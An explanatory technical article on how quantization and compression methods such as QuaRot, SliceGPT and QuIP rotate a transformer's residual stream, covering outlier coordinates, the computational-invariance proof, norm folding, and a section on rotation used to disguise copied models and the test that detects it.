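# How quantization and compression methods rotate a transformer's residual stream

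## Background: the residual stream, outlier coordinates and low-precision numbers

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through dozens of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Its coordinate system is largely arbitrary, because one can rotate the axes and adjust the model's weights to match without changing the model's output.

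Several compression methods use this freedom. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) and *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) rotate the residual stream so that its numbers can be rounded to 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. SliceGPT rotates it so that some coordinates can be deleted, and QuIP applies a related idea to one weight matrix at a time.

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs at least 350 GB at 16 bits per weight (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *SmoothQuant*). At 4 bits it would need about a quarter of that. But trained transformers produce extreme values in a few particular coordinates, and these make rounding less accurate.

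### The residual stream and the blocks around it

Most of the experiments with rotation use Meta's Llama models or close relatives, whose design Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out in a few equations. Write the residual stream of one token as a row vector x with d entries, its coordinates (many papers say channels or dimensions). Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and every block F does the same thing to the stream:

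x ← x + F(Norm(x))

Norm is a rescaling step. The block takes a normalized copy of the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back.

An attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several heads, each of which multiplies the normalized vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A final matrix, W_out, maps the heads' combined results back to d entries. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory when texts are long or there are many users.

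A feed-forward block works on each token separately:

F(x) = (SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down

W_gate and W_up widen the vector, typically to three or four times d. SiLU is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_down then returns the result to width d. After the last block, the model normalizes the stream again and multiplies it by a final matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

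The description of transformer blocks as reading from and writing to a shared stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A block reads by multiplying the stream by a weight matrix, and writes by multiplying its result by another weight matrix and adding the product to the stream. Nothing else happens to the stream between blocks, so whatever one block writes stays there until another block cancels it. The nonlinear steps, which treat each entry separately, all happen inside the blocks, after multiplication by a weight matrix. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives no coordinate a special role.

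### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

The normalization step needs a closer look, because it is the one operation on the stream itself that might depend on the coordinates. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older version. It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned gain g and a learned bias b to each coordinate:

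LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributes little and dropped it:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

In "Root Mean Square Layer Normalization", models with RMSNorm performed about as well as models with LayerNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster. The Llama models use RMSNorm. Before any gain or bias is applied, the two methods give the same result when a vector's entries average to zero, but otherwise they can differ a lot. For example, the vector (3, 4) has mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so with gains of 1 and no bias, LayerNorm gives (−1, 1), while RMSNorm gives about (0.85, 1.13).

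RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d, so RMSNorm without its gain rescales every vector to length √d and keeps its direction. The gain scales each coordinate separately, but a weight matrix always follows it, so one can multiply the gain into that matrix.

### Orthogonal matrices

An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix Q for which QQᵀ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Qᵀ therefore undoes multiplying by Q. In this literature, "rotation" means multiplication by any orthogonal matrix, including those that reflect.

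In two dimensions, a rotation by an angle θ sends (x₁, x₂) to

(x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ, x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ)

Squaring the two entries and adding them gives x₁² + x₂², because the cross terms −2x₁x₂ cos θ sin θ and +2x₁x₂ sin θ cos θ cancel and cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The length is therefore unchanged. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because the squared length of xQ is xQQᵀxᵀ = xxᵀ.

Rotating a vector preserves its length but changes its individual entries, which is the purpose of rotating it. A 45-degree rotation turns (10, 0) into about (7.07, 7.07), making the largest entry about 30% smaller. A second 45-degree rotation gives (0, 10), and the largest entry is 10 again. So rotation doesn't inherently shrink large entries, but it does shrink them if the vector started out along an axis.

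### What an outlier does to rounding

Quantization means storing numbers, or computing with them, using only a small set of values. The common symmetric scheme divides the largest absolute value in a group of numbers by 2^(N−1) − 1, where N is the number of bits, to get the step size s, often called the scale. The divisor is 127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits. The scheme then divides each number by s and rounds the result to the nearest integer, which at 4 bits is between −7 and 7. Multiplying that integer by s gives an approximation of the original number. Rounding each number independently in this way is called round-to-nearest.

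Here is a vector of four entries at 4 bits, and the same vector with its first entry made twenty times larger:

| | Without outlier | With outlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vector | (0.70, −0.42, 0.26, 0.11) | (14.00, −0.42, 0.26, 0.11) |
| Step size s | 0.1 | 2 |
| Divided by s | (7, −4.2, 2.6, 1.1) | (7, −0.21, 0.13, 0.055) |
| Rounded | (7, −4, 3, 1) | (7, 0, 0, 0) |
| Multiplied back | (0.7, −0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | (14, 0, 0, 0) |

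In the left column, rounding changes no entry by more than 0.04. In the right column, it leaves the large entry unchanged and turns every other entry into zero. An entry rounds to zero when it is smaller than half a step, which is 1/14 of the largest entry at 4 bits and 1/254 at 8 bits. Outliers can therefore be much larger at 8 bits before the other entries round to zero.

### Weights, activations and the W4A4KV4 shorthand

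Weights are the numbers a model stores, and activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Activations are harder to round. Weights are known in advance, so there is time to round them well. Activations depend on the input, so the model has to round them as it produces them, as *OneComp* (2026), an overview of compression techniques, explains. Xiao and colleagues also found that the weights of a typical layer have a flat, uniform distribution, while the activations have many outliers around 100 times larger than most other values.

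One remedy is to use more than one step size. Xiao and colleagues found that the outliers stay in the same few coordinates from token to token, so a separate step size for each coordinate should solve the problem, and in simulation it does. They rounded the activations of OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, to 8 bits and averaged its accuracy over four language tasks. The 16-bit model scored 69.5%. The rounded version scored 33.1% with one step size for a whole matrix of activations, 32.9% with one per token, and 69.4% with one per coordinate.

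Hardware does not handle a separate step size for each coordinate efficiently. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum over coordinates, x₁W₁ⱼ + x₂W₂ⱼ + … + x_dW_dⱼ. If all of a token's coordinates share a step size, it factors out of the sum, so the chip can add up products of small integers at full speed and rescale once at the end. Step sizes that differ between coordinates do not factor out. Practical methods therefore use one step size per token (or per matrix), so a single large coordinate ruins the precision of the rest.

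Many methods round only the weights and leave the activations alone. This saves memory, but the chip has to convert the weights back before multiplying, so the main computation still runs at high precision. Fast integer arithmetic needs both the weights and the activations to be integers. Papers summarize these choices by listing the number of bits for weights, activations and KV cache, in that order. W4A4KV4 means 4 bits for each, and W4A8KV16 means 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and a cache left at 16 bits.

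Researchers mostly measure the damage from rounding with perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always split its probability evenly between 12 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 12.

### Outlier coordinates

According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Timkey and van Schijndel first identified in 2021 that a few coordinates take extreme values, in GPT-2. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) showed in *LLM.int8()* how much this matters for quantization. They counted a coordinate of the vectors entering the attention and feed-forward blocks as an outlier if it reached an absolute value of 6 or more in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. These coordinates held values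 up to 20 times larger than the others. By the arithmetic above, 4-bit rounding with a shared step size would turn a value at a twentieth of the maximum into zero.

Very few coordinates are involved. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all of them in just 6 coordinates. Around that size the outliers spread from some layers to every layer, and from about 35% of tokens to 75%. (Plotted against the model's perplexity instead of its size, the growth looks smooth.)

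Simple 8-bit rounding begins to fail at the same point. Rounding with one step size per matrix raised perplexity on web text from 13.30 to 14.59 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and from 12.45 to 19.08 for a 13-billion-parameter model, making the larger model worse than the smaller one.

The outliers can't simply be removed either. Setting those few coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1%.

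### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes massive activations, which are easy to confuse with outlier coordinates. The paper loosely defines a massive activation as a single value above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median size in its hidden state (the residual stream at one layer). In Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. At most four of some 40,000 values were massive activations, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533 and only at the starting token and the first period or line break.

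An outlier coordinate is large for many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a large value in one coordinate of one special token. Using a version of Dettmers's criterion, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier coordinates in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them contained a massive activation. When each token has one step size, a massive activation makes rounding less accurate only for its own token, while an outlier coordinate does so for most tokens.

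Massive activations act like constants built into the model. Setting the four in Llama 2 7B to zero made perplexity infinite, but fixing them at their average values left it unchanged at 5.47. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces them to one or two early blocks, usually feed-forward blocks, that add the huge values to the residual stream. They remain there until a few late blocks cancel them by adding the same values with the opposite sign. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that a single coordinate of the input to such a feed-forward block determines whether the massive activations appear.

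Most newer models still have massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) checked 24 recent open models in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* and found them in 20. Three of the four exceptions belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, whose values stay unusually small throughout. The largest value in each of the 24 models ranged from the hundreds to 696,320 in Google's Gemma 3 27B, and in 22 models it was in the residual stream.

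### Why single coordinates are a surprise

Outlier coordinates should not appear if the coordinate system is arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) argues that if a model represents a feature of the text as a direction in the stream, and that direction has no special relation to the axes, then each coordinate should get roughly 1/√d of the feature's size. In the paper's test model d was 1,280, so the share was about 3%. A feature of size 100 would show up as values of around 3 across all the coordinates, rather than as 100 in one of them. Yet a typical layer of that model had 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers. Something in the model or its training favors the axes, a tendency called basis alignment.

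To measure it without choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, which captures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the d entries of one token's vector, kurtosis is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. The fourth power gives large entries much more weight. Kurtosis is 1 if all entries are equal in size and half of them are negative, and close to d if only one entry is nonzero. It is 3 for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. An arbitrary basis should also produce 3, since the entries of a random direction in a space of many dimensions look like draws from a Gaussian. A kurtosis well above 3 reveals a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out, because the features could be Gaussian.

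Liu and colleagues measured kurtosis above 200 in many layers of Llama 2 7B. A random rotation reduces it to about 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution, both in that model and in the one Elhage and colleagues trained.

Before rotation, there were two main ways of dealing with outliers. Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and rounded the rest to 8 bits, which brought their 13-billion-parameter model back to its original perplexity of 12.45. Xiao and colleagues divided each coordinate of the activations by a factor and multiplied the matching weights by the same factor, which made the activations easier to round but the weights harder.

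## Why a trained transformer can be rotated without changing its output

Rotation is an alternative to both of these remedies. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that rotating the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm leaves its output exactly the same, provided the weights change to match, and called this property computational invariance.

### The theorem and its proof

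Let Q be any orthogonal matrix with d rows and columns. Four kinds of matrices touch the residual stream:

- W_embd, the embedding matrix, has one row per vocabulary token and supplies the stream's starting value.
- W_in stands for any matrix through which a block reads the stream: the query, key and value matrices in an attention block, and W_gate and W_up in a feed-forward block.
- W_out stands for the matrix through which a block writes to the stream, which in a feed-forward block is W_down.
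- W_head turns the final stream into token scores.

Suppose for now that the norms have no gains. The theorem states that the following replacements leave the model's output unchanged for every input:

| Original | Replacement |
| --- | --- |
| W_embd | W_embd Q |
| W_in, in every block | Qᵀ W_in |
| W_out, in every block | W_out Q |
| Bias added after W_out, if any | The bias times Q |
| W_head | Qᵀ W_head |

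Biases added after W_in or W_head stay the same. Tracing the residual stream through the model proves that the rotated model has xQ wherever the original has x.

1. **Embedding.** The stream starts as a row of W_embd Q, which is the original row times Q.
2. **Norm.** RMS(x) depends only on the length of x, and rotation preserves length. So RMSNorm(xQ) = xQ / RMS(xQ) = xQ / RMS(x) = RMSNorm(x)Q.
3. **Reading.** The block computes RMSNorm(x)Q · QᵀW_in = RMSNorm(x)W_in. Q has cancelled, so everything inside the block works with the same numbers as before.
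4. **Writing.** Where the original block's output was F, the new one's is FQ, because W_out now ends in Q.
5. **Adding.** The new stream is xQ + FQ = (x + F)Q, so it is again the original stream times Q. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for the next block.
6. **Head.** The scores are RMSNorm(x)Q · QᵀW_head = RMSNorm(x)W_head, as in the original model.

Real implementations of RMSNorm add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) include this constant in their version of the proof in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, and the result still holds. They also point out that the rotation Q doesn't need to commute with the nonlinear steps, because it cancels before them and is applied again after them.

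Because of step 5, the whole model has to share one Q. If a block wrote its output with a different rotation P, the sum xQ + FP would not be a rotated copy of x + F. SliceGPT uses a different rotation for each block, but this requires an extra matrix multiplication on the residual path. Sharing one rotation also has a drawback, since the best rotation differs from layer to layer. *PrismQuant* (2026), a quantization method, fits its shared rotation to data pooled from all layers.

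In *ARO*, a paper about training, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) tested this on a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters. One shared rotation left its next-token predictions essentially unchanged, while giving every matrix its own random rotation changed them significantly.

### An example with two coordinates

In a small example, the stream is x = (7, 1) and Q has rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), a rotation of about 37 degrees. The model has a single block with two hidden units and a ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative entries to zero.

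- W_in has rows (1, −1) and (3, 2), so QᵀW_in has rows (−1, −2) and (3, 1).
- W_out has rows (−2, 1) and (1, 1), so W_outQ has rows (−2.2, −0.4) and (0.2, 1.4).
- W_head scores a single token with weights (2, 1), which become (1, 2).

| Step | Original model | Rotated model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stream | (7, 1) | (5, 5) |
| After RMSNorm (RMS is 5 in both) | (1.4, 0.2) | (1, 1) |
| After W_in | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
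| After ReLU | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| After W_out | (−4, 2) | (−4.4, −0.8) |
| New stream | (3, 3) | (0.6, 4.2) |
| After RMSNorm (RMS is 3 in both) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Token score | 3 | 3 |

The rotation evened out (7, 1) but turned (3, 3) into the lopsided (0.6, 4.2), so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the rotated numbers will be easier to round.

### Folding the gains into the next matrix

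The norms in real models do have gains, so step 2 fails. Suppose the gains are 1 and 2 in the example. Normalizing (7, 1), applying the gains and then rotating gives (0.88, 1.16). Rotating first, then normalizing and applying the gains, gives (1, 2). The gains form a diagonal matrix diag(g), and as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states, diag(g)Q generally differs from Q diag(g) unless all the gains are equal.

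The solution is to multiply the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating:

(RMSNorm(x) diag(g)) W_in = RMSNorm(x) (diag(g) W_in)

One multiplies row i of every matrix that reads from the norm by gᵢ and sets the gain to 1. In QuaRot, Ashkboos and colleagues combine the two changes, so that a key matrix W_k, for example, becomes Qᵀ diag(g) W_k. The last norm's gains go into W_head. (Some models use a single matrix as both embedding and head. Rotation would preserve this, but folding the gains into the head generally doesn't, so the model then needs two separate matrices.)

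Without folding, most rotations would change the model's output. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if the gains stay in the norms and no two coordinates have the same gains in every norm, the only orthogonal matrices that preserve the output are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. These are useless for quantization because they move an outlier to another coordinate without making it smaller.

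### Turning LayerNorm into RMSNorm

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which depends on the coordinate system. Thrash and colleagues explain that the mean singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. *KroQuant* (2026) measured the effect by rotating random vectors of 64 entries, normalizing them, rotating them back, and comparing the result with normalizing alone. With RMSNorm, the largest difference was 0.0000017, which is rounding error. With LayerNorm and four other common norms, it was on the order of 1, about as large as the normalized entries.

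Ashkboos and colleagues get around this in SliceGPT by rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm with a matrix multiplication in front:

LayerNorm(x) = RMSNorm(xM) diag(g) + b, where M = I − (1/d)𝟏ᵀ𝟏

Here 𝟏 is a row of d ones, and multiplying by M subtracts the mean. For (3, 4), xM is (−0.5, 0.5), and RMSNorm turns that into (−1, 1), which is what LayerNorm gives.

We can then apply M where values enter the stream, by multiplying W_embd, every W_out and any bias that follows W_out by M on the right. Everything added to the stream now has mean zero, so the stream does too, and plain RMSNorm gives the same result as LayerNorm did. The gains fold into the next matrix as before, and adding bW_in to that matrix's bias accounts for b. The converted model has the same output as the original and can be rotated freely.

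Skipping the conversion may do little damage in some models. When Gong and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with LayerNorm in their small transformer and rotated it without the conversion, its predictions barely changed. But that model was untrained, and the damage depends on how far the stream's mean is from zero, so the result may not hold for trained models.

Software for rotating models follows the same sequence. Xilinx's *Rotations in Brevitas* describes how the Brevitas quantization library merges the gains, converts LayerNorm to RMSNorm, and then rotates the model. Huawei's MindStudio toolkit uses an adapter for each model that lists which norms to fold into which matrices, which matrices need the mean subtraction, and which pairs of matrices to rotate.

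### Why only rotations work

If the network had no norms, one could multiply the stream by any invertible matrix A, not just a rotation, by putting A after W_embd and every W_out, and A⁻¹ before every W_in and W_head. Steps 3 to 6 of the proof would still hold, because they require only that A has an inverse.

RMSNorm rules out most of these matrices. Some fixed matrix B would have to undo A after the norm, for every x:

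RMSNorm(xA)B = RMSNorm(x)

This means that xAB / |xA| = x / |x|, where |x| is the length of x, or xAB = (|xA| / |x|) x. So AB turns every vector into a multiple of itself. Only multiples of the identity matrix do that, so |xA| / |x| is the same number c for every x. The matrix A therefore multiplies the length of every vector by c, which means it is c times an orthogonal matrix.

For example, if A multiplies the second coordinate by 7, it turns (7, 1) into (7, 7) and raises the RMS from 5 to 7. Normalizing and then dividing the second coordinate by 7 gives (1, 0.14) instead of (1.4, 0.2), so both entries are 5/7 of their correct values. The same steps produce no error for the vector (1, 0). Since the error differs from vector to vector, no fixed matrix can correct it.

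The factor c is harmless because the next norm removes it, apart from the effect of the small constant under the root. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) therefore describes the symmetry as a positive number times an orthogonal matrix, both shared by all layers. *FPTQuant* (2025) also rescales each token's stream by its own factor, which the last norm removes. In one block, this reduced kurtosis from 2,278 to 544. Each factor depends on the input, so the model must compute it at run time.

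The limit applies only to the stream itself. Xiao and colleagues can rescale coordinates individually because they do it after the norm, where the gains can absorb the factors. The matrix also doesn't have to be square. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that the matrix can map the stream into a space with more coordinates without changing the model's function, as long as it preserves lengths and angles.

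### Rotations inside a block

Q cancels as soon as a block reads the stream, which leaves the vectors inside the block unchanged. A 4-bit model has to round those vectors too, so rotating them separately would be useful. Whether this adds computation when the model runs depends on what lies between the matrix that produces the vectors and the matrix that multiplies them next.

**Values and outputs.** Nothing gets in the way here. Let X hold the normalized stream, with one row per token. A head with value matrix W_v contributes

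P X W_v W_out

to the stream, where P holds the attention weights and W_out is the part of the output matrix that belongs to this head. P mixes tokens, not coordinates, so W_v and W_out are effectively multiplied together. One can replace them with W_vR and RᵀW_out for any rotation R of the head's size, and R cancels. (Any invertible matrix would also work, with its inverse in place of Rᵀ, since there is no norm in between.)

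The heads' outputs are not added together before W_out, so each head can have its own R. In many newer models, though, several heads share one value matrix and must also share R. *ConQuR* (2026), another quantization method, learns these rotations separately for each layer. Mixing coordinates across heads requires extra computation because each head has its own P. QuaRot does this mixing with an extra step at run time.

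**Queries and keys.** A head compares a query q with a key k through the product qkᵀ. Rotating both by R leaves this product unchanged, since qR(kR)ᵀ = qRRᵀkᵀ = qkᵀ. In a model that adds position information only at the start, one could store R in the query and key matrices. Llama and most other recent models instead use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair.

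The position encoding turns queries and keys after they are multiplied by the weights and before they are compared. If T_m is the turn at position m, merging a rotation R into the weights changes the score from qT_mT_nᵀkᵀ to qRT_mT_nᵀRᵀkᵀ. The two are equal in general only if R commutes with the turns. An R that turns each pair of entries by a fixed angle commutes, but it can't mix different pairs, so it can spread an outlier over two entries at most. QuaRot therefore rotates queries and keys at run time, after the position encoding.

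**The feed-forward block.** SiLU and ReLU act on each entry separately, so their effect depends on the axes. In the example, ReLU turned (2, −1) into (2, 0). Rotating (2, −1) by Q first gives (2.2, 0.4). ReLU doesn't change this vector because it has no negative entries, so rotating back gives (2, −1). One can reorder the hidden units without changing the output, but not rotate them before the nonlinearity. One can, however, rotate the hidden vector just before W_down and store the opposite rotation in W_down. No earlier matrix can absorb the first rotation, so QuaRot performs it at run time.

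### Norms on a block's output

Some architectures break the symmetry of the stream itself. Google's Gemma 4, for example, also normalizes the output of each block and applies gains to it before adding it to the stream. If z is the vector that enters W_out, the update becomes

x ← x + RMSNorm(zW_out) diag(g)

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* shows that the standard replacements fail here. Rotating W_out gives RMSNorm(zW_out)Q diag(g), but the term added to the rotated stream must be RMSNorm(zW_out) diag(g)Q. The gains can't be merged into a later matrix, because an addition comes right after them, or into W_out, because the norm is in between.

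QuaRot and ConQuR avoid the problem by describing only models that normalize a block's input and not its output. MindStudio's adapters and similar per-model lists record where gains can be folded into a matrix, but the gains on a block's output have no such matrix. An exact solution is to leave W_out unrotated and multiply by Q after the gains, but this adds a multiplication to every block at run time. Gemma 4 also multiplies the whole stream by a single number after each layer, which doesn't interfere with the rotation because multiplication by a number commutes with any rotation.

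### How many rotations there are

Q has d² entries, but they are not independent. Each of its d columns must have length 1, and each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs of columns must be perpendicular. That leaves

d² − d − d(d − 1)/2 = d(d − 1)/2

free parameters. With d = 2 there is one, the angle. With d = 4,096, the width of Llama 2 7B, there are 8,386,560, or about 8.4 million. The separate rotations of values add almost as many. A head with 128 entries has 128 · 127/2 = 8,128 free parameters, and the model has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), which makes about 8.3 million more.

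The rotated versions of the model have different weights but the same output. People compressing a model choose whichever version is convenient, but others can choose among them for other purposes.

### Disguising a copied model

Someone who copies an open model can rotate it to hide where it came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studies how to tell from two models' weights whether they come from separate training runs. The paper lists six changes that disguise a model without changing its output: reordering the stream's coordinates, reordering hidden units, rotating the stream, rotating queries and keys (within the limits set by the position encoding), replacing the norms' gains, and rescaling the feed-forward matrices.

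In 2024, Zeng and colleagues proposed comparing models using products of weight matrices in which a rotation cancels. These products leave out the gains, so Zhu and colleagues were able to defeat the method by rotating the model, folding the old gains into the weights, and putting arbitrary new gains in the norms, with the weights adjusted to compensate. Before these changes, two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B had similarity scores of 0.98 to 1 with the original. Disguised copies scored between 0.03 and 0.16, and unrelated models between −0.01 and 0.13. Zhu and colleagues' own simpler tests also failed on the disguised copies.

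Comparing the models' outputs is not a reliable substitute. It would identify a copy that someone has only rotated, but fine-tuning changes the output. Code Llama is derived from Llama 2 7B, yet its predictions differed more from Llama 2 7B's than those of the first Llama model did, even though the first Llama was trained separately.

The test that worked uses the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, which can't be rotated. Zhu and colleagues run the same text through both models and record each hidden unit's values after W_gate and after W_up. They match the units of one model to those of the other twice, once using each set of values, and check whether the two matchings agree. Rotating the stream doesn't change these values, because Q cancels before they are computed. Reordering the units doesn't hide the copying either, because the two sets of values are multiplied entry by entry and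 so must be reordered in the same way. For every disguised copy, the test gave a value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest positive number that 64-bit floating point can store at full precision. This value hasn't been proven to be a valid p-value, but across 141 pairs of unrelated models it was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a valid p-value should be.

### Training in rotated coordinates

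Rotated versions of a model compute the same function, but they don't necessarily train in the same way. Adam, the standard optimizer, scales the update of each weight separately, so its steps depend on the coordinate system. ARO, the method of Gong and colleagues, makes use of this. For a weight matrix with gradient G, it computes the update

ΔW = −η R f(RᵀG)

where η is the step size, R is a rotation and f is the rule of an ordinary optimizer. The gradient is rotated, f turns it into a step, and R rotates the step back. With plain gradient descent, f(G) = G and R would cancel, so the method only makes sense with an f that depends on the axes. ARO recomputes R from the current gradient and the behavior of f. In training runs with up to 8 billion active parameters, it was 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, a variant of Adam, and 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast as Muon, a newer optimizer.

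Gong and colleagues suggest that such methods work because they exploit the rotational symmetry of the residual stream, but the evidence is mixed. By default, ARO gives each matrix its own rotation, which the theorem doesn't allow, so the speedup alone is weak evidence for this explanation. Gong and colleagues also tried sharing one rotation across the whole model, as the theorem requires. This raised the final loss from 3.150 to 3.158 in one small model and lowered it from 3.132 to 3.126 in another. The lowest losses in both models, 3.148 and 3.116, came from a scheme that respects only part of the symmetry, since it lets the rotation change from layer to layer and ignores the residual addition.

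## QuIP and QuIP#: rotating each weight matrix before rounding it

About half a year before SliceGPT, *QuIP* (Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) rotated one weight matrix at a time, rounded it to as few as 2 bits per weight, and undid the rotation whenever the model used the matrix. It left the activations unrounded.

QuIP treats a layer as y = Wx, where x is a column of n inputs. W therefore has n columns and one row for each of the m outputs.

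### The proxy loss

Rounding W to Ŵ changes the layer's output by (Ŵ − W)x. QuIP measures the damage by the average squared length of this change over sample inputs, as Nagel and colleagues had proposed in 2020:

ℓ(Ŵ) = E‖(Ŵ − W)x‖² = tr((Ŵ − W) H (Ŵ − W)ᵀ), where H = E[xxᵀ]

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second form follows from the first because each row e of the error matrix changes one output by ex. The square of that change is e xxᵀ eᵀ, which averages to eHeᵀ, and the trace adds up these averages over all rows.

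H has one entry for each pair of inputs. Researchers call it the Hessian because, up to a factor of two, it is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to each row of weights. Chee and colleagues estimated it from 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long. The loss is a proxy because it measures the error in one layer's output, while the aim is to preserve the output of the whole model.

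When H has nonzero off-diagonal entries, one rounding error can offset another. Suppose a layer has two inputs that are always equal, so that H is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, and weights (0.4, 0.4) that must be rounded to integers. Round-to-nearest gives (0, 0), an error of −0.4 in each weight, and a loss of (−0.4 − 0.4)² = 0.64. A better method rounds the first weight to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the second weight, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1. The errors are then −0.4 and 0.6, and the loss is (−0.4 + 0.6)² = 0.04.

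QuIP's rounding method, LDLQ, does this for whole matrices. It rounds the columns of W in order, first adding to each a weighted sum of the errors in the columns already rounded. The coefficients in this sum come from a factorization of H. Chee and colleagues proved that LDLQ has the lowest average and worst-case loss of any method of this kind, provided it can round to any integer. They also constructed an example where LDLQ does worse than round-to-nearest when restricted to a finite grid. LDLQ is equivalent to GPTQ, an earlier, widely used rounding method, as they also proved, so the new part of QuIP is its processing of W and H before rounding.

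### Incoherence

An m × n matrix W is μ-incoherent if

max |Wᵢⱼ| ≤ μ ‖W‖_F / √(mn)

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the right-hand side is μ times the root-mean-square entry. The smallest μ that works is the ratio of the largest absolute entry to the root-mean-square entry. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) points out that this ratio is the crest factor, a standard measure of how far a signal's peak exceeds its typical size. It is 1 if all entries have the same absolute value and √(mn) if only one entry is nonzero. A low μ makes W easier to round because the grid doesn't have to be widened to cover a few extreme weights.

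The condition on H concerns its eigenvectors, which are directions in input space. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how much a rounding error in that direction affects the layer's output. H is μ-incoherent if no entry of any unit-length eigenvector exceeds μ/√n in absolute value. The lowest possible μ is again 1, and the highest is √n, which occurs when an eigenvector lies along a coordinate axis.

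The 2 × 2 matrix of ones shows why this helps. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, so μ is 1. A diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0 has the same eigenvalues, but its eigenvectors lie along the axes. With the diagonal matrix, only errors in the first weight affect the loss, so adjusting the second weight can't compensate for them. Over random weights, round-to-nearest has an average loss of 1/6 with either matrix. LDLQ has an average loss of 1/12 with the matrix of ones and 1/6 with the diagonal matrix.

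Chee and colleagues proved more generally that if only k eigenvalues of H are nonzero, LDLQ's average loss is at most μ²k/n times that of round-to-nearest. Real Hessians come close to this case. In OPT models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, the vast majority of Hessians had fewer than a quarter of their eigenvalues above 1% of the largest.

### Rotating W and H together

To make both matrices incoherent, QuIP draws two random orthogonal matrices, U with m rows and V with n rows, and replaces

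W with W̃ = UWVᵀ and H with H̃ = VHVᵀ

This leaves the quadratic form in the proxy loss unchanged:

tr(W̃H̃W̃ᵀ) = tr(UWVᵀ · VHVᵀ · VWᵀUᵀ) = tr(UWHWᵀUᵀ) = tr(WHWᵀ)

VᵀV cancels twice. In the last step, moving U from the front of the product to the back doesn't change the trace, and UᵀU then cancels. The same calculation holds with the error Ŵ − W in place of W. So rotating a rounded version of W̃ back gives an approximation of W with exactly the same loss under H as the rounded version has under H̃.

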